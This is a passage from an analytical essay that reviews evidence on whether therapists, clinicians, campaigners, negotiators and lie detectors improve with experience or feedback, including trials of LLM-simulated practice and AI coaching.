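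The flat trend also appeared in Germany, where Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022. Their paper, *Does practice really make perfect?*, concluded that experience and outcome were largely unrelated. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* reports that the German data covered 241 therapists and about 3,400 patients, and that improvement shrank by only 0.03 SD for every 100 patients a therapist had treated. The corresponding figure for the American clinic is 0.2 SD, although few therapists there had treated close to 100 patients. The secondary analysis also reports new results from trials of depression treatment. In one trial, improvement was about the same however many clients the therapist had treated. In another, it shrank by 0.58 points on a 27-point depression scale for every 100 clients.

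### Clinics where therapists improved

Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues found better results at the Calgary Counselling Centre in Canada. They followed 153 therapists there for seven years and found that patients' average improvement grew by 0.035 SD a year, nearly three times the size of the yearly decline at the American university. Over seven years, that would add up to about a quarter of an SD. Individual therapists improved too, so the gain did not come only from hiring better ones.

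Both clinics measured outcomes at every stage, so measurement alone cannot explain the difference. In an article for the Society of Clinical Psychology, three of the researchers write that supervisors at Calgary also routinely reviewed patients' outcomes with the therapists. Every two weeks, staff could meet an outside consultant to discuss patients who were not improving and choose particular skills to practise, such as building a good working relationship with a patient. Therapists at the university could choose whether to use the scores.

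This result is consistent with the case for deliberate practice, but the record can't establish that deliberate practice caused it. Calgary combined measurement, review, consultation and practice, and James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service*, point out that their effects are hard to separate. The Calgary study also had no comparison group of similar therapists who went without them. Patients could have become easier to treat over the seven years, or therapists who knew that supervisors would review their scores could have encouraged patients to report progress.

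James and colleagues studied a National Health Service therapy service in England whose poor results had led to an official audit. They focused on 35 therapists who worked there throughout three 18-month periods. Patients did better in the second period, when managers led an effort to improve results, and better again in the third, when therapists received individual feedback and worked on their own weaknesses. In the third period, the share of the variation in outcomes that depended on which therapist a patient saw fell by more than 60%.

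Staff turnover can't explain these gains, since the same 35 people appear in every period. But a service audited after an unusually bad year will often recover somewhat without the auditors' help. The larger gain in outcomes also came in the managers' period, before the individual feedback began, so we can't credit deliberate practice with most of the recovery.

More direct evidence about practice comes from *The role of deliberate practice* (2015), in which Chow, Miller and colleagues compared 17 therapists who had treated 1,632 clients. Years of experience did not predict the clients' results, but the time therapists spent trying to improve their skills did. In *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2018), Miller, Hubble and Chow report that the most effective quarter had spent 2.8 times as many hours on this as the others during their first eight working years. A quarter of 17 is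 only four or five people, and they may have been more talented or more motivated to begin with. Miller and colleagues, who promote deliberate practice, acknowledged that none of the large randomised trials under way in 2013 had been completed by 2018.

Close supervision may also help a therapist with one patient without making her better with the next. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan of 45 trainees whose supervisors reviewed recordings of their sessions. Clients' distress fell as trainees gained hours of experience (an effect of 0.31 SD), but the link was no stronger for later clients than for earlier ones. Chow infers that the trainees learned how to help particular clients but did not become better therapists overall. They may not have learned even that, because clients averaged about 60 sessions, so each client was getting further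 into treatment as the trainee gained hours and may have been recovering for other reasons.

### A low ceiling or poor feedback?

Therapists might not improve even with good feedback if outcomes depend mostly on the patient, including how ill he is, what is happening in his family and how much he wants to change. In that case, even a perfect therapist could do little better than an average one. Differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variation in patients' outcomes at the American university, although James and colleagues put the usual figure at 5% to 7%.

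These percentages correspond to modest differences between therapists. If therapists account for 1% of the variation, the patients of a therapist who is better than 84% of her colleagues would improve by about 1.05 SD, compared with the average of 0.94. If therapists account for 6%, her patients would improve by about 1.21 SD. Differences of this size matter across a whole service. James and colleagues cite a 2012 study with 19 therapists whose results were consistently below average. If average therapists had treated their patients, another 265 people would have recovered.

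But the gap between therapists doesn't measure how much they could improve. If every therapist were equally mediocre, the choice of therapist would explain none of the variation, yet all of them might still be able to improve a great deal. Calgary's gain over seven years was about twice the university's gap between an average therapist and one better than 84% of her colleagues. If even half of Calgary's gain came from skill, there is more than a little room to improve on ordinary practice.

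Under the same objection, therapists may also be growing more skilled without any visible effect on their patients. If so, ratings of their skill should rise with experience. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, raters scored 29 therapists on standard role-plays. The more experienced therapists scored somewhat lower, though the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it shows no sign of hidden improvement.

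Therapists may simply have too few patients to learn from. At the university, the SD of patients' improvement was 1.10 on the scale used here, and the average therapist treated 39 patients. By the formula in the previous section, a therapist who tried two approaches on 19 patients each could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.0 SD or more, which is larger than the average improvement. The busiest therapist, with 360 patients, could have detected a difference of about 0.32 SD. Because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, many would also have improved somewhat without treatment, so a therapist cannot conclude from a good score that she caused the improvement.

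A low ceiling on skill would hold back AI as well as people, but a system that treated 100,000 patients could overcome the shortage of cases. We can't tell from therapists' records how much each of these explanations contributes. AI systems have already beaten championship debaters at political persuasion, though largely by writing more, so the ceiling for that skill, at least, is above the level of very good human performers.

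### Experience and clinical judgement

Clinicians also have to judge people when they diagnose patients and predict how they will fare, which is closer to lie detection than treatment is. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies of whether clinicians with more education or clinical experience made more accurate judgements, and found a small but reliable advantage of 0.15 SD or less. *A comprehensive meta-reanalysis of the robustness of the experience-accuracy effect* (Spengler and Pilipis) later used a larger set of studies and again found only a small effect.

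An advantage of 0.15 SD means that a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 54% of the time. A study would need about 700 clinicians in each group to detect such a difference reliably. That helps explain why so many individual studies found none, and why researchers had generally concluded that experience made no difference.

Experienced clinicians' small advantage may not come from learning on the job. As in the sales example, the less accurate clinicians may have left the profession, and some of the advantage could also come from formal education. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, clinicians get plenty of practice, but often with weak cues and little feedback on whether they were right.

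### Campaigners' predictions

Unlike therapists and clinicians, political campaigners choose messages for thousands of people they will never meet. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether campaigners can tell which messages work. The researchers collected 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security. To measure each message's effect, they randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three of the issues or to read none, and then asked for their opinions (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

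Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages would work. Among the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance, and neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

Chance variation in the measured effects would make any forecaster look less accurate than they are, and so would a lack of real differences between the messages, which all came from professionals. But both problems apply equally to practitioners and the public, so neither can easily explain why practitioners had no meaningful advantage. The study doesn't show whether campaigners are good at other parts of their job. A canvasser who can't rank written messages may still be good at noticing what worries a voter she is talking to.

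Practitioners were more realistic than the public about how much messages persuade. Members of the public expected much larger effects than the messages had. After Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were no longer meaningfully better than the public's. A campaigner could learn from almost any campaign that persuasion is difficult, but learning which message is best is much harder, because an election gives a single result for everything the campaign did.

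Practitioners did better in two other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did. Every group overestimated the effects, and the laypeople may have done worse mainly because they overestimated more. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, asked experts about ways to strengthen support for democracy. Practitioners were better at identifying the interventions that worked, and academics were better at identifying the ones that didn't. Some experts can therefore predict some kinds of persuasion, but neither study shows that they learned to do so through years of practice.

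Campaigns can get around the problem by running experiments. Kalla advises practitioners to test messages on survey samples, as some campaigns already do, instead of trusting their instincts. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, studied 146 advertising experiments that campaigns had run. They too found it hard to predict which advertisements would persuade people. But a campaign that tests several can use the best one without knowing why it works, so test results should be a better guide than experience.

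## Training experiments with counsellors and negotiators

Career records can't show why the Calgary therapists improved, because the clinic combined measurement, review and practice. Researchers can separate their effects by randomly assigning people to different kinds of training. Some counselling experiments gave everyone similar practice and varied the feedback, while some negotiation experiments gave everyone the same cases to study and varied what people did with those cases.

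### Learning to interview clients

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. With a heavy drinker, for example, the counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the drinker says, and tries not to argue or confront. This form of persuasion suits experiments because trained coders can listen to a recording and count how often the counsellor does each of these things.

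In *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004) repeat an old comparison of ordinary clinical practice to golf in thick fog. The golfer feels the club strike the ball but can't see where it lands, and could practise for years without improving. (The lead researcher is William Miller, who co-wrote the method's manual, not the Miller who promotes deliberate practice among therapists.) In an earlier pilot study, 22 probation counsellors left a two-day workshop believing they had mastered motivational interviewing, and were less interested in further training, although their recordings showed only modest improvement.

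The 2004 trial recruited 140 licensed professionals who treated drug and alcohol problems and had been counselling for an average of 14.7 years. Everyone received the manual and training videos, and one group had only these for the first four months. The other four groups attended a two-day workshop. Afterwards, one group received no more help, one received written reports on its recorded sessions, one had up to six half-hour telephone sessions with a coach, and one had both the reports and the coaching. The reports compared each clinician's behaviour with expert targets, such as the share of questions that were open.

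Clinicians recorded a session with a real client before training and again four months later. They also interviewed an actor the morning after the workshop. The table gives the coders' average overall rating on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 was the standard for proficiency.

| Training | Before | Morning after workshop, with an actor | Four months, with a client | Clinicians who sent a four-month recording |
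|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and videos only | 3.65 | | 4.13 | 23 of 23 |
| Workshop | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 | 14 of 24 |
| Workshop and written feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 23 of 33 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 28 of 34 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 | 18 of 26 |

The workshop-only group slipped back, while the groups that had feedback, coaching or both kept their gains. Comparing written feedback alone with the workshop alone best isolates the effect of correction, because coaching sessions also added practice through role-play. By the four-month recording, the clinicians had received written feedback on only two sessions.

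These averages make the case for feedback look stronger than it is. The workshop-only group started lowest, and its average at four months was still 0.85 points above its pre-training level, compared with a gain of 1.31 for the group with written feedback. Miller and colleagues say the workshop-only gains returned to baseline, but their figures don't support this. They found no significant difference when they compared the four workshop groups on all six measures together. But with about 20 recordings per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 SD or more between any two groups, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

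The group that started with only the manual and videos later attended the workshop and received written feedback, but four months afterwards its average rating was 4.18, hardly higher than before. The average rose to 5.15 at the next recording, after coaching, but by then only 13 of the group's 23 members were still sending recordings.

The workshop had also taught clinicians to treat a client's talk of changing as a sign that the interview was going well, and resistance as a signal to try something else. Miller and colleagues hoped that clinicians who noticed these cues would learn the method from their clients. If so, the workshop-only group should have improved as it saw more clients, but its average fell. Apparently, clinicians who knew which cues to watch still needed someone to check how they responded to them.

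Later trials give firmer evidence about how long the skill lasts. *Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) combined 21 studies of 987 practitioners, including the 2004 trial. Skill rose by 0.76 SD during a workshop. Trainees then lost 0.30 SD, about two-fifths of the gain, over the next six months unless they received further feedback or coaching. Those who received feedback or coaching kept the gain (a change of +0.03 SD). Changing the workshop, for example by adding booster sessions or splitting it into smaller parts, made no detectable difference.

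Three or four sessions of feedback or coaching were enough to maintain trainees' skill. More support seemed to help a little. Trainees who had at least five hours of it improved by another 0.19 SD in six months, a quarter of what they had gained in the two-day workshop. So most of the improvement came early, and later feedback mainly prevented it from fading. Such upkeep is less necessary for an AI model, because its parameters stay fixed after training.

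The amount of support was not randomly assigned across these studies, and motivation could explain some of the pattern. Skill rose by 0.12 SD where most trainees attended their sessions and fell by 0.29 SD where many dropped out, as one would expect if motivated trainees both attend and improve. Volunteers for such trials are probably more motivated than most practitioners. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, struggled to recruit for a trial of six supervision sessions, and warn that the 174 people who joined may have been unusually motivated.

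### Practising on simulated patients

Language models make practice much easier to arrange, because a trainee can talk to a simulated patient at any time. They also make it easier to give every trainee the same kind of practice. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novices each had three text conversations with patients played by GPT-4o. The first and last were ten-minute tests and the second was 20 minutes of practice. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read feedback from another model on each message they had sent. The feedback pointed out strengths, explained what to improve and suggested different wording.

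Among novices who practised without feedback, the share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points between the two tests, while among those who practised with feedback it rose by 5.4 points. The difference of 15 points is a large effect (0.72 SD). The feedback group also got better at asking questions (by 6.6 points) and at reflecting back what the patient had said (by 3.7 points). The practice-only group did not improve reliably at either, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so feedback may not have caused those gains.

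In both groups, the share of messages containing inappropriate suggestions fell by five to six percentage points. Louie and colleagues had instructed the simulated patients to resist suggestions, and the novices learned from this to make fewer. The patients reacted no differently to empathetic messages than to other ones, so the novices had no reason to keep being empathetic. The practice-only group therefore learned only what the simulation rewarded. The last patient was also less open about feelings than the first, which may have made empathy harder, though both groups faced the same patient.

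The practice-only group became more confident in its listening skills, although its empathy declined. When asked afterwards what they had done well, 48% of this group mentioned making suggestions, compared with 14% of the feedback group. Some described repeatedly rephrasing the same solution to try to persuade the patient.

A larger experiment also found little benefit from a few attempts without correction. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, asked 968 Americans to comfort a simulated person in three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some had both and some had neither. A language model scored how well they did on six behaviours, such as acknowledging feelings and not giving unwanted advice. The researchers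 then counted the people whose scores rose by more than measurement error could explain:

| Help between conversations | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Videos | 9.0% |
| AI feedback | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI feedback | 26.3% |

The average score rose by 0.98 SD with the AI coach and by 0.55 SD with the videos, which last about a minute and a half in total. General instruction therefore produced a good part of the improvement, and comments on the person's own messages added to it. Few people simply copied the coach, since a full recommended phrase appeared in only 1.3% of later conversations in the AI-feedback group.

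The people in this experiment could not judge their own performance well enough to correct it. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown the other person that they understood, but the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively, and the two ratings were almost unrelated. Similarly, clinicians in the 2004 trial who agreed more strongly that they were good listeners were no more likely to reflect back what clients said.

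Both AI experiments tested skills soon after teaching them, and on the same behaviours the feedback covered. Louie and colleagues trained their feedback model and their scoring programs on the same expert annotations, so any mistake in those annotations would affect both. Three short conversations are also a weak test of repetition. The results show that beginners gain little from a few unaided attempts, but not whether hundreds would help more.

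### What a signed deal doesn't tell the negotiator

A negotiator knows exactly what terms she obtained, so her feedback seems better than a counsellor's. But she can't tell whether those terms were good unless she knows what the other side would have accepted.

Suppose a shop owner and a supplier have to agree on a delivery time of 1 to 11 days and a payment date 0 to 10 days after delivery. Each day of faster delivery is worth £400 to the shop owner and costs the supplier £100. Each day's delay in payment is worth £100 to the shop owner and costs the supplier £400. Neither knows the other's figures. The table shows what three possible deals are worth to each side, compared with getting its worst terms on both issues.

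| Deal | Worth to the shop owner | Worth to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues: delivery in 6 days, payment after 5 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Trade: delivery in 1 day, payment at once | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Trade and press harder: delivery in 1 day, payment after 5 | £4,500 | £2,000 |

Each side could have had £1,500 more than the first deal gave it by giving way on the issue it cared less about. But if another supplier has offered the shop owner terms worth £2,000, she will probably be pleased with the first deal, because it is worth £500 more than that offer and meeting in the middle seems fair.

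Suppose she does make the trade and gets £4,000. If the supplier would have walked away from anything worth less than £4,000 to him, she has done as well as she could. If he would have accepted £2,000, she could have had another £500. The contract is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it which is true.

She could still learn from her own results, without seeing any supplier's figures, if she varied her approach. If the value of her deals varies between suppliers with an SD of £1,500, then by the earlier formula she would need about 16 deals of each kind to detect the £1,500 advantage of trading over splitting. A negotiator who always splits the difference never makes this comparison, however many deals she signs. Finding out whether it pays to press for the last £500 would take about 140 deals of each kind, and some suppliers would walk away while she was learning.

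### Comparing cases and watching experts

Trading across issues is easy to explain, but people who have studied an example of a strategy often fail to use it in a negotiation that looks different on the surface. In *Avoiding Missed Opportunities in Managerial Life* (2000), Thompson, Loewenstein and Gentner gave management students two cases that illustrated the same principle. Some students advised the people in each case, while the others compared the cases and worked out the principle. When the students later bargained face to face, those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle as those who had given advice. Students who had written better advice were no more likely to use the principle.

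In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003) found the same advantage among teams. Teams that analysed the two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. The teams that compared the cases and the teams that analysed them separately saw the same two examples, so extra material can't explain the difference. Comparison seems to have helped students notice the structure the cases shared and so recognise it the next time. Students can learn a valid cue this way without outcome feedback, since neither group found out before the test how well it had bargained.

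The strategy may have been easier to use in these experiments than it would be at work, because students in this line of research usually bargained with partners who had done the same exercise. At work, a trained negotiator may face someone who sees every issue as a fight over who gets more.

Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven tested outcome feedback more directly in *Learning Negotiation Skills* (2003). After a first negotiation, some students learned what the other side had really wanted, which is the information missing from the shop owner's contract. Others studied negotiation principles, compared cases or watched skilled negotiators. A baseline group got no training beyond negotiating. Students who had compared cases or watched skilled negotiators then reached deals that were better for both sides than the baseline group's. Those who had learned the other side's interests or studied principles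 did not do significantly better than the baseline group, but they weren't significantly worse than the two successful groups either, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome feedback is useless.

A negotiator who finds out what the other side wanted in one deal learns what she missed, but not what to look for in the next deal, which will involve different issues and a different person. Similarly, the business students who lost money over 20 rounds of bidding saw every result but rarely worked out why they were losing. The students who watched experts improved the most but were the least able to explain what they had learned, much like the nurses who could spot infections before they could name the signs.

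Research on more experienced negotiators suggests that practice can help when it is part of a course. In *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, Van Boven and Thompson (2003) examined how people understood a negotiation, including how its issues fitted together. Training through experience was more likely than instruction to give people the understanding typical of negotiators who reached the best possible deals. After ten weeks of such training, negotiators understood the problem much as successful novices did, but in more abstract terms. Some novices therefore reach a similar understanding without the course. A ten-week course also normally includes discussion of each exercise, so the result doesn't show that repetition alone helps.

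### AI coaches for negotiators

AI coaching has produced less impressive results in tests with negotiators than with counsellors. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 267 people to prepare for a workplace negotiation with a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT or a handbook. People liked rehearsing with the AI, but often found its advice long-winded and fragmented. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), Duddu, Parekh and colleagues report that people felt more empowered with the handbook than with either AI system, and found it easier to use. They suggest that people preparing to negotiate need to move back and forth between parts of the problem, which is easier with a handbook than in a step-by-step conversation.

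This evidence is about how prepared people felt, and similar feelings were a poor guide to skill in the counselling experiments. It doesn't show which group would have negotiated better deals.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) measured how well people did in bargaining games with several parties. Groups with no AI scored 0.537 on average. Groups whose members could consult an AI coach while they bargained scored 0.026 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51), though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true gain could be almost a fifth of the no-AI score. The largest gain, 0.084, came when people could let an AI bargain for them, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several kinds of help. The study also tested help during a game, whereas training aims to leave people more skilled once the help is gone.

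### From coded behaviour to real clients

Most of the counselling scores describe what the counsellor did, and a technically better interview may not move the client. In the pilot study of probation counsellors, the number of replies that fitted the method rose by 47%, but their clients talked no more about changing and resisted no less. Talk about changing predicts whether clients later change their behaviour.

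In the 2004 trial, Miller and colleagues measured the same kind of talk, but not whether clients drank less. Four months after the workshop, clients had become significantly more willing to discuss change only in the group whose clinicians received both feedback and coaching. That group sent 18 recordings, and clinicians chose which session to submit, so the result reflects their best work. A significant change in one group but not the others is also weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups.

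Some of the apparent improvement after the workshop probably came from replacing real clients with actors. The next morning, the actors responded much better than real clients had before training, in all the groups, but they tended to follow the same script whichever clinician they met. Simulated clients can also be too difficult. Clinicians who played clients during training were far more stubborn than the clients they met at work. One novice in the Louie experiment worried that real people would often praise a suggestion just to end the conversation. If so, a counsellor may get more accurate feedback on bad advice from a simulation than from a client.

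The AI coaching trials have not yet involved real clients. Kumar and colleagues came closest by asking 150 people to read pairs of conversations and choose the more empathetic one. When the scoring model rated one conversation ten points higher than the other, readers chose it 93% of the time. But the AI coach raised scores by only about 2.9 points. The researchers say readers would prefer a conversation improved by that much about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies about 58%. Readers may also judge a conversation differently than the person who needed comforting would.

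In nearly all the counselling experiments, the feedback that helped was correction by experts. Clinicians learned how many of their questions were open, but not whether a client had stopped drinking. An expert can point to the exact sentence that needs work, without waiting months for a result or depending on how one unusual client reacted, so people can learn from very few conversations. But the experts have to know what works. Teaching the wrong cues could make people perform worse, which is a particular danger in lie-detection training.

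Feedback on outcomes could reveal tactics that the experts have missed, but few people can measure enough conversations to benefit from it. The debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues coached with such feedback are an exception. An AI developer could use both kinds of feedback, with expert scores to correct each message and measured results to find where the experts were wrong.

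## Experiments on people who try to detect lies

Counselling coaches could correct trainees because they knew which behaviours to encourage. Teachers of lie detection can do the same only if liars reliably behave differently from honest people, and the differences seem to be small. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged on the spot, without training or equipment, whether someone was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Their accuracy varied little from study to study.

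When lies are rare, a judge with this accuracy mostly accuses people who are telling the truth. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 statements are lies. An average judge flags about 24 of the lies, but she also flags about 370 of the 950 truths. Only 6% of the statements she flags are lies, compared with 5% of all statements. Her accusations would be right more often than wrong only if at least 45% of statements were lies.

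A few judges could be excellent despite the average, but probably not many. Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that judges' scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Luck alone would spread scores that widely on a test of 25 statements, and more widely on a shorter one. Many tests are shorter (the police experiments below used eight or ten recordings), so most people with high scores were probably lucky.

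### Police officers and students

Police officers have much more practice than most people at judging suspects. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) tested whether this practice helps. The researchers filmed inmates in a Massachusetts prison. Each man gave a true confession to the crime that had put him there and a false one to another inmate's crime, which he made up from a one- or two-sentence description of that crime. The researchers chose ten confessions by ten different men, five true and five false, and played them to 61 students and 57 investigators, who averaged 11 years in law enforcement.

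| | Correct, with video | Correct, sound only | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 53.4% | 64.1% | 6.21 |
| Investigators | 42.1% | 54.5% | 7.35 |

Both groups were more accurate with sound alone than with video, which fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that people judge lies they hear more accurately than lies they see. Kassin and colleagues suggest that police training may make this worse. A leading interrogation manual tells officers to watch for averted eyes, slouching and grooming gestures, none of which is a reliable sign of lying. The investigators with more years of experience were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of −0.26).

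Ten confessions are a small sample, however. Each man appeared only once, so a single inmate who looked honest while lying could lower everyone's accuracy by ten percentage points. The 42% therefore doesn't show that officers generally do worse than chance. But the students judged the same recordings, and the investigators' 11 years of police work gave them no visible advantage over the students.

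Inmates with nothing to lose may also be harder to read than suspects who fear prison. Kassin and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which officers did distinguish truths from lies in recordings of real police interviews, but it had no comparison group of ordinary people. In a 2001 study, officers did no better than chance when judging televised appeals by people who had killed the relatives they claimed to be looking for. US Secret Service agents, the best professionals in a 1991 study, scored 64%, the same as the students who heard these confessions without seeing them.

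### Wrong cues or weak cues

People may be poor at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues, or because there are few valid cues to rely on. Teaching could correct the first problem but not the second.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates these explanations. It treats cues as a lens through which a judge sees something hidden, in this case whether a person is lying:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

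- r_a is the judge's accuracy, as a correlation between judgements and the truth.
- R_e is how well the best possible combination of the measured cues predicts lying.
- R_s is how consistently the judge's decisions follow those cues.
- G is how closely the judge's way of weighting the cues matches the best way.
- C is how well the judge picks up anything useful that the measured cues leave out.

G is low if people use the wrong cues, and R_e is low if the cues are weak. If R_e is 0.2, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is a correlation of 0.144. That is about 57% correct when half the statements are lies and she judges half the statements to be lies. Teaching her to weight the cues perfectly (G = 1) raises this to only 58%. Doubling the strength of the cues instead (R_e = 0.4) raises it to 64%.

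Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, used this model to analyse earlier research. They first examined which of 66 cues correlated with being judged a liar, across 153 samples of people. Speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent were much more likely to be judged liars (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49). Eye contact mattered little (−0.15), although people around the world say that liars look away. The cues that made people seem deceptive largely matched the cues that accompanied actual deception, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. When they combined the cues in a lens model, the match was very strong. They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy is low mainly because liars don't behave very differently from honest people.

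Individual cues do seem to be weak. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, reviewed the meta-analyses and listed the average differences between lies and truths that one of them found in 2003. The last column below shows how accurate a judge could be by using one cue perfectly and nothing else, assuming half the statements are lies and the cue follows bell curves of equal width for lies and truths.

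| Cue | Studies | Difference between lies and truths | Accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 24 | 0.30 SD less in lies | 56% |
| Pitch of voice | 21 | 0.21 SD higher in lies | 54% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 SD more in lies | 53% |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 SD | 50% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 SD | 50% |

The estimates have also shrunk as evidence has accumulated. In 1981, the estimated difference in vocal pitch was 2.26 SD, more than ten times the figure in the table.

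Individual experiments look much more promising. Levine describes a 2014 analysis by Hartwig and Bond of 125 research reports, in which the cues measured in the average study together identified about 68% of statements correctly. The best single cue accounted for most of this accuracy, but it differed from study to study. Levine's main explanation is overfitting. Researchers choose the combination of cues that best fits their own recordings, including accidental patterns, and rarely test it on anyone else's. If a researcher measures ten cues in 100 interviews and none of them is related to lying, the best-fitting combination will still typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with lying. The average correlation in the 2014 analysis was 0.52, so chance could explain a good part of the apparent success, though probably not all of it.

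Some cues may indicate lying in one set of recordings and honesty in another. In 2005, Levine and others taught some people four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and taught others four cues that it had found useless. People taught the supposedly valid cues did worse at telling lies from truths than people taught the useless cues or no cues. When the researchers measured the cues in the recordings, three of the four supposedly valid ones did differ between lies and truths, but in the opposite direction from earlier studies.

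Inconsistent cues are a worse problem for a learner than weak ones. A person or an algorithm can combine many weak cues if each consistently indicates the same thing. But if a cue indicates lying in one speaker and honesty in the next, experience with the first speaker makes the judge less accurate with the second. Levine has a rival theory to defend, in which good lie detection depends on what people say and the context in which they say it. But his strongest evidence, the shrinking estimates, comes from meta-analyses by many different researchers.

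### Differences between liars

The recordings in the 2005 experiment came from only two speakers, each of whom told four truths and four lies. The speakers differed on seven of the eight cues, by 0.41 to 2.72 SD, while lies and truths differed on only four, by 0.20 to 0.35 SD. A judge who watches both speakers will therefore mainly notice that one seems more nervous or confident than the other, which is little help in telling who is lying. Comparing a speaker with his normal behaviour may not solve the problem either, because on four of the cues the same speaker varied by 0.41 to 0.84 SD from one truth to another, or from one lie to another.

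Some people are therefore more believable than others whether or not they are telling the truth. This helps them when they lie, but it isn't skill at deceiving as defined earlier, which can only be judged by comparing how often listeners believe a person's lies with how often they believe the same person's true statements. Trying hard to seem honest doesn't reliably help, since Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed.

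In the doctoral thesis *My Mum was a cop…*, Kenrick ran four studies of people lying in interviews and in writing to find out whether lying is a skill that people develop through practice. Kenrick found some effect of practice, but people who lied a lot were not necessarily good at it. The expert liars lied selectively and for a purpose, and judged their own performance more accurately. Responding to feedback was the hardest part of the skill for liars to show, and Kenrick suggests this may be because they get almost no feedback in everyday life.

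A listener who sees through a lie may politely say nothing, which can make the liar think the lie worked. This limits the advantage in learning that liars have over their listeners. A fraudster who gets paid has clearer evidence of success than someone who lies about why he missed a party.

But Kenrick's method has an important weakness. To avoid depending on listeners' biases, she scored liars by how little they displayed the most reliable cues to deception. If those cues are as unstable as Levine argues, a liar with a good score might not fool anyone. Counting how often people believe each speaker's lies and truths would be a more direct test.

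### Lessons in spotting lies

Courses in lie detection produce modest gains. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained and untrained people. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 SD. In the 11 studies that reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, it improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 SD but on truths by only 0.06 SD.

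Much of this gain may come from suspicion. People who call more statements lies will catch more lies even if they are no better at telling lies from truths, but they will also accuse more honest people. In figures Levine cites, training raised the share of lies caught from 49% to 55% and lowered the share of truths recognised from 58% to 56%. At those rates, if 5% of statements are lies, training raises the share of accusations that are correct only from 5.8% to 6.2%. Hauch and colleagues also found that teaching people cues to honesty, instead of cues to lying, improved accuracy only on truths, as we would expect if training mainly changed what people were inclined to believe.

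Some of the rest may come simply from having had a lesson. In another of the 2005 experiments, the researchers taught people cues that distinguished the lies in the test recordings. This is unrealistically favourable, because a real teacher can't know in advance how the next liar will behave. People who learned these cues got 58% right, compared with 56% for people who learned useless cues and 50% for people who had no lesson. Perhaps any lesson makes people pay closer attention.

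Hauch and colleagues found that lie-detection training had larger effects when it was based on what people say, and only small effects when it was based on feedback or nonverbal behaviour. One popular kind of nonverbal training teaches people to recognise microexpressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a bogus course or no training, then had each person judge five videos. The microexpression group was no better at detecting lies than the other groups. But with about 30 people per group and so few videos, the experiment could reliably detect only a gain of about 16 percentage points or more.

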